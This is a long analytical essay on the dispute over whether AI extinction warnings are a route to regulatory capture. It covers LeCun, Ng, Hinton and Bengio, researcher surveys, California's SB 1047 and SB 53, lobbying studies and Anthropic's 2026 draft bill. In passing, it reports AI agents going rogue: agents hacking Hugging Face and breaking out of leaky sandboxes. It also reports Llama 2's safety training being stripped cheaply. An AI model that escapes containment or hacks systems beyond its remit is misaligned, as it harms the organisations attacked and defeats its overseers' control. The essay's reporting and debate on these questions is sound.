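On 31 October, LeCun shared Ng's newspaper interview with a joke about his own employer, writing that at least one big technology company was releasing open models "and not lying about AI existential risk". According to VentureBeat, he then added, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used." His own post had used the word, though perhaps only to echo the headline on Ng's interview. He explained that he thought some of the technology leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk", but that they were wrong and exaggerated it.

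According to Ng, the companies created fear because they didn't want to compete with open source. LeCun blamed the "superiority complex" he had described to the Financial Times. He thought it led the companies' heads to believe that they could safely build advanced AI but "the populace" could not, and that superhuman AI was just around the corner and would resemble the language models of 2023. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report from the VivaTech trade fair, shows that he was still using the phrase "superiority complex" years later.

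This version of the charge is harder to rebut than Ng's. A chief executive who sincerely thinks that only a few careful companies can handle AI will want rules that keep everyone else out, so proof of sincerity, such as warnings given long before there was any money in AI, is no defence. But LeCun's phrase in the interview, "under the guise of AI safety", suggests a pretence, so he seems either to have softened his view within a couple of weeks or never to have settled it. A superiority complex also can't explain Hinton's or Bengio's warnings, since neither claimed that he should be the one to build the technology. LeCun told Hinton that both he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put research "under lock and key" and protect their business.

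Meredith Whittaker had no stake in Meta's models, and her criticism was harsher. She was president of the messaging app Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Business Insider quotes her calling the fear a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies were using to promote their products.

LeCun had a commercial interest through his employer, Meta. Its Llama 2 was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which put it a generation behind OpenAI's best. A company in that position gives up little by releasing its model free, and doing so reduces what its rivals can charge. The Decoder suggested that Meta wanted Llama to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Google's Android is for phones. Developers would build on Meta's standard, and Meta could earn money from additional services.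 Meta could have paid for a licence more easily than almost any other company, but a ban on publishing weights would have ended the strategy. The Decoder also argued that LeCun could have worked anywhere and may have started Meta's open-model policy himself, in which case his convictions shaped the company's interest more than the reverse.

Supporters of open AI also included both companies with a commercial interest and campaigners acting on principle. On 31 October Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which favoured open AI. Ng and LeCun both signed it, and it eventually collected 1,821 signatures. The first few dozen signatories include Joelle Pineau of Meta, three people from Mistral AI including Arthur Mensch, two from Hugging Face, and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. All of these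 firms stood to gain from light rules on open models. But the list also includes Amba Kak of AI Now, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who had spent years criticising technology companies, and two researchers from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

The text is milder than LeCun's posts. The signatories accepted that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities" and said they disagreed about how developers should release them. They rejected the idea that tight proprietary control was the only protection against society-wide harm, and warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. They did not mention extinction, so signing the text is not evidence that someone thought the danger was imaginary.

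### Nuclear weapons and open models

Hinton's most quoted contribution was his reply to LeCun on 31 October. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," he wrote, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys, "so it should all be OK".

Hinton was mocking the argument that if everyone has powerful AI, the well-meaning majority will defeat the rest. This plainly fails for nuclear weapons, because a single attacker can destroy a city and a defender's larger bomb can't restore it. The comparison is also unfair in that language models, unlike bombs, are very useful. No open model of 2023 could do damage on a nuclear scale, so the comparison applies to the future models Hinton expected and doesn't refute LeCun's case for the open models of the day. Neither man established how anyone would recognise when a model had become too dangerous to release.

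On 1 November, LeCun said that regulating the deployment of products was fine, and that it was necessary for driver assistance and other life-critical uses. He opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". Biden's executive order, signed two days earlier, had set a compute threshold, though only for reporting.

This resembles Ng's distinction between a technology and its applications, and it is especially hard to apply to open models. When Meta publishes a model's weights, it shares research and also gives a finished tool to anyone who wants it. If publication counts as research, a rule on products applies only to the companies that later build something with the model, and would miss a person who downloads it to do harm without ever deploying a product.

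Bengio replied to LeCun the next day in an interview for Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He agreed with LeCun that human-level AI might arrive within a few years to a few decades, but said that LeCun could not know it would be safe, because "nobody knows", and that it was dangerous to offer reassurance without strong evidence. He shared some of LeCun's concern about capture, saying that governments should listen to independent voices as well as to technology companies and that the concentration of power was "the number two problem", after existential risk. Both men feared that a few companies would control AI, but they ranked that fear differently because they disagreed about how likely a worse outcome was.

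In July 2024, after many debates with LeCun, Bengio set out the case at length in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024). He granted that open release was plausibly doing more good than harm for the time being, because academics needed open models for safety research. But he still objected, as he had at the Senate forum, to letting chief executives decide which later models were too dangerous to publish. He asked readers whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. This is a better comparison than Hinton's because a DNA sequence, like a model's weights, is information that anyone can copy for free.

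He then took up the argument about good and bad AIs, saying that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that an AI will behave well, and that a majority of good systems may not be able to stop a few bad ones if attack is easier than defence. An attacker could develop a bioweapon in secret and release it everywhere at once while the defenders were looking for a cure. People can also misuse closed models by tricking them into ignoring their safety training, but attackers find weaknesses more easily in an open model, and its developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

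Bengio disputed that open weights would do much to remedy concentrated power. Although downloading a model is cheap, training the next one is expensive, and as costs rose very few organisations would be able to do it. He proposed putting representatives of the public and independent scientists on those organisations' boards, and giving trusted researchers supervised access to the code. Such boards would depend on governments that the companies had not already captured, and Bengio himself wrote that the technology lobby had blocked or watered down legislation in many countries. He was describing capture that produces weak rules, whereas LeCun had warned of capture that produces strict ones. Bengio's remark does not answer that warning, because some companies can lobby for strict rules while others lobby for weak ones.

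The quarrel also brought LeCun unexpectedly close to Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in May. Marcus had long argued that language models do not understand the world, and in 2022 LeCun and Hinton had both rejected his claim that deep learning had "hit a wall". Now LeCun was making much the same point about understanding to the Financial Times. Marcus was amused by this in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, and urged readers to tell European officials that "you don't want big tech to run the world". He shared LeCun's low opinion of the models and his fear of corporate control, and wanted regulation because of that fear.

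### How many researchers shared the fear

On 29 October LeCun claimed to Tegmark that most academics were on his side. He said that they favoured open research and that very few believed in the doomsday scenarios, with Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell as the vocal exceptions. In late November Hinton objected that by judging the risk of an AI takeover to be tiny, LeCun gave great weight to his own opinion and hardly any to the opinions of equally qualified experts.

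By coincidence, a large survey of researchers had closed five days before that post. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The study came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Random subsets of the respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from one of three causes:

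| Cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. The medians were the same in the 2022 survey for the two questions it included, each answered by about 150 people.

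LeCun was right if he meant that few researchers expect a catastrophe. Half of them put the chance at 5% or less on the most general question, and when Grace and colleagues asked all respondents about the long-run effects of human-level AI, only one in ten gave a 25% chance or more to outcomes as bad as extinction. But even a 5% chance of such an outcome is serious, so he was wrong if he meant that few researchers take the possibility seriously. He did have some support on another point, as about 55% of the 671 people asked thought that concern about future AI risks was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently thought the risk was real even though they believed the public was confused about it.

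These estimates are imprecise. The group asked about a disaster caused by inability to control AI gave a higher median than the group asked about a disaster caused by AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on the form of the question. Low response rates could also bias the results if worried people are keener to answer. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the subject only vaguely in their invitations and offering participants $50, and they found no sign of a large bias. Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to an adapted version of the first question was between 40% and 60%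 at a public event at Harvard.

Publishing papers on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. This could be because reflection makes people more worried or because worried people reflect more. The median for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2% in a 2019 survey, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and 5% for a similar question in 2023.

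Rough probability estimates are still relevant to Hinton's complaint. As with Ng's estimate, most of LeCun's overall risk estimate can come from the small chance that he is wrong. Even if he otherwise thought the risk was zero, he could keep his overall estimate below 1 in 10,000 only by giving the colleagues who say 5% less than a 1 in 500 chance of being right. To defend that confidence, he would need very good arguments about how future systems will work, and in 2023 he was also saying that nobody had yet designed those systems.

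The median response in the survey was 5% among respondents in both industry and universities. If the fear came mainly from commercial interest, one would expect it to be stronger in industry, although that group presumably included people from companies with opposing interests in regulation.

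## What companies lobbied for, and the dispute's return in 2026

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States to turn the warnings of 2023 into binding law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and AI companies had to take a position on specific legislation. The bill gave their leaders an opportunity to support rules that would burden competitors, if that was why they had talked about extinction.

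### SB 1047 and its opponents

The bill required no licence. In its final form it covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It required the developer to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent it. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

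The cost threshold kept start-ups out. Even Meta's largest open model fell below the compute threshold. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A successor trained with three times as much computation would have crossed the threshold. Meta would then have had to take reasonable care over modified copies too, unless whoever modified them had spent more than $10 million doing so. People had stripped the protections from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, so Meta might have been held responsible for dangerous changes that cost very little. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, so open developers would not have faced an impossible task, but their worry about modified copies was reasonable.

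OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made many of the changes, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

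Ng and LeCun also opposed SB 1047. Ng repeated his argument that lawmakers should regulate applications instead of technology, and LeCun argued that making developers liable for bad uses of their technology would stop them developing it. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill and called it the "bare minimum" in a joint letter with Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing in part that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This argument is close to Ng's point about electric motors.

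So Ng and LeCun opposed SB 1047 alongside OpenAI and Google, which ran two of the three laboratories whose heads LeCun had accused of wanting strict rules. OpenAI may have preferred a single federal licence to a state law, so its opposition doesn't prove that Altman was insincere in 2023. But he had told senators that the regulatory pressure "should be on us", and the bill would have put it there. Anthropic's support fits LeCun's suspicion better, but the limits on enforcement it requested would have helped every covered developer, including Meta.

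In September 2025 California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they seem unlikely to protect incumbents from start-ups.

### What studies of lobbying found

Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by pushing for a higher compute threshold and a wider open-source exemption. The experts also said that Mistral's Cédric O, a former senior French official, had lobbied for a provision that would exempt his company.

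Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts in government, universities and non-profits, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The experts worried most about weak or absent rules, and most thought US policy did not yet amount to capture. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought developers were not yet trying to keep rivals out, since their products were not yet profitable, a reason that has since become less convincing. Another thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

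A former congressional staffer described how a large company could still gain from regulation by asking for a law that requires what it already does. Such a law would cost the company little and force competitors to adopt the same practices. Ng's charge is more plausible in this form than as a claim about a campaign of fear, and the tactic would work just as well with a law about privacy or bias.

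The sample was small and not random, so the interviews are better evidence of what informed people expected than of what companies did. They are also awkward for Ng, because three interviewees reported that companies were pushing lawmakers to do what he had proposed, which was to regulate particular uses of AI rather than general-purpose systems. Another had heard the industry argue that open source drives economic growth. These arguments aren't wrong just because lobbyists repeat them, but the same is true of Hinton's warnings.

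Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, political contributions and the hiring of former officials. They searched 100 news articles by hand, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances. They also grouped the accompanying arguments into 11 narratives. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. They are much more hostile to the industry than Wei and colleagues, and want policymakers to treat its influence as an emergency.

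Talk of extinction is not among the 27 mechanisms or the 11 narratives. The closest mechanism is "hyping technologies", which means promoting what AI can do on the basis of speculation. The list also contains the opposite tactic, playing down risks. One of the three periods from which Birhane and colleagues took their Reuters articles ran from October 2023 to February 2024, when Ng and LeCun were making their accusations and Britain held a summit about catastrophic risk. If companies were using the fear of extinction as a major tactic, one might expect it to appear in the articles from that period.

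It is weak evidence, though, because news reports miss most private lobbying. The coding also took a lot of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, and had none in common for 35.

Executives' public statements support the same conclusion. Most heads of the largest technology firms played extinction down, and by late 2024 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also talking about it less. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI named only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs. The next month Amodei published a long essay about how well things could go. Both men had more to gain from regulatory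 protection as their companies grew, yet they talked less about the fear that was supposed to help them get it.

Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes an earlier attempt to influence what lawmakers heard about AI. Mark Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm, so in 2014 he invited Musk to dinner to persuade him to tone down his warnings. He brought several Facebook researchers for support, including LeCun.

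### LeCun and Ng renew the accusation

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that Claude had done most of the work. Senator Chris Murphy responded by urgently calling for regulation. LeCun told him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said these people were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open models.

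Anthropic had published few technical details that outsiders could check, so some doubt was fair. But the hackers had used a closed model. That made the report embarrassing for Anthropic and a poor argument for restricting open models, except that Anthropic had been able to see the misuse and close the accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

The dispute grew much larger in 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's open models. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views. The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to "pace the frontier" by coordinating to slow AI progress.

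An economist in Stigler's tradition would be wary of this call, because leading firms that agree to produce less, or more slowly, are acting as a cartel. The agreement would also be hard to sustain without government help, since competitors would catch up if only the leaders slowed down. A lasting slowdown would therefore either end the incumbents' lead or require rules that bind everyone near the frontier, including open developers. That makes LeCun's fear for open models more reasonable here than it was about SB 1047, though it does not show that Amodei wants the slowdown in order to hold back competitors.

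Ng responded on Bloomberg TV on 17 September. He said the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He had once written in The Batch that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, but he was again making claims about the industry's motives.

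Coxon is a bad example of an industry campaign, because he had quit and was attacking the companies. Within days other technology workers had turned the format of his post into a joke, and Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, found that people were imitating one another rather than coordinating. The outlet was less careful when it claimed that Europe had already "settled the argument in law" because the AI Act lists loss of control among the risks of general-purpose models. A legislature can require companies to assess a risk, but it can't determine how large the risk is.

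In *Fortune* on 1 October, LeCun said that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He also blamed effective altruism, a movement that has devoted much money and effort to reducing AI risk, for "paranoia" inside the laboratories.

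His diagnosis of the incidents may well be right, but it is a strange reason for having no concerns. In 2023 he objected that calls to regulate AI research implied that engineers were incompetent or reckless. Now he himself said that many laboratories lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity and that the incidents had been "totally preventable". If companies fail to take simple precautions with the agents they have, that is an argument for outside inspection, whatever one thinks about extinction.

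He also called Amodei "deluded", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a cynical plot because it implies that Amodei believes what he says. LeCun had already wavered between these two explanations in 2023.

LeCun's own interests had changed by then. He had left Meta and was running AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves, for industry. It competes for investors with the companies whose language models he disparages. But he had a low opinion of those models long before he founded the company, so his stake in it explains his views no better than Anthropic's valuation explains Amodei's.

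### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to a few congressional offices. Most other evidence of what the companies want comes from public speeches and open letters. The complaint about the draft was that it was too weak.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require companies to have outside evaluators assess their models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act sets standards and licensing requirements for the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model. The court would not have to defer to the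 department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

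The draft looks much milder for small and open developers than the licensing schemes of 2023. It concerns "frontier" developers, so a start-up with a modest model would presumably fall outside it. A newcomer that built a frontier model would need an evaluator but no licence, and the evaluation would probably be cheap. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected self-certified auditors to compete to offer the least burdensome audit at the lowest price, which would be bad for safety but would do little to keep competitors out. The security provisions could matter more to open developers. If they require a company to keep its model's weights secret, nobody could publish a frontier model's weights and comply.

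Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement and disputes it point by point. Cimino said that the thresholds came from existing California law, that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, and that Anthropic would revise the language on state laws. Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy.

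In the weeks around Amodei's public call for a slowdown, his company, Anthropic, was offering Congress a bill that didn't include one. Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction risk very seriously, thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first. The company had a particular reason to fear government power, because officials had already intervened against one of its models, Fable 5, in what he called an ad hoc way. If the draft bill was an attempt at regulatory capture, it was the kind most of the experts had feared in early 2024, in which companies push for weak rules.

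### Was there a plot, and would it matter?

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the accusation the day before the leak, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He calls the story of a plot clearly false because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the company heads were worried before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

He supports the first point with the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. He also cites people who gave up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which may have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too.

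His evidence about Amodei is even stronger. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a long discussion of the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of it. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to make companies cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. The 2026 call to slow down therefore looks like a later version of an old plan. Amodei's fear also predates Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so it seems very unlikely that he invented it to protect the company.

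This refutes the claim that Amodei made up the danger for profit. It is a much weaker answer to what LeCun told Hinton in 2023, that he was "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to lock up AI research. A sincere warning can have that effect, and the more obviously sincere it is, the more useful it is to a lobbyist. Amodei's beliefs in 2013 also don't show what his company's lobbyists would ask for in 2026. Alexander's third reason comes closest to LeCun's point, because a plot to profit from warnings is stupid only if the warnings aren't profitable. That depends on the rules that result, and SB 1047, SB 53 and Anthropic's draft are better evidence about it than anyone's personal history.

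David Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the people giving the warnings are sincere but wrong. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that they belong to a closed community, the Rationalists, whose members have talked one another into extreme beliefs. He sees marketing hype as a by-product of their warnings. He still wants to slow the industry, by opposing new data centres, because he fears that the race will make everything else worse. He expects companies to abandon any voluntary agreement that becomes inconvenient, and he doesn't trust the Trump administration to regulate AI.

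Karpf usefully distinguishes sincerity from truth, but his account of the Rationalist community doesn't explain the fears of Hinton and Bengio, who did not get them from a Rationalist forum. He also writes that Rationalists want the industry to regulate itself, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, asked the Senate in 2023 for government licences and an international ban on smarter-than-human AI.

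Some people who fear extinction think their own side has neglected the effects of regulation. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI governance at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *ai regulation is unsafe* that supporters of regulation against extinction risk had not thought much about how capture might make that risk worse. This could happen under Anthropic's draft. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator a laboratory picks for itself would probably be the government's only source of information from inside that laboratory. An evaluator that wanted to be hired again might not tell officials about a dangerous model in time for them to go to court.
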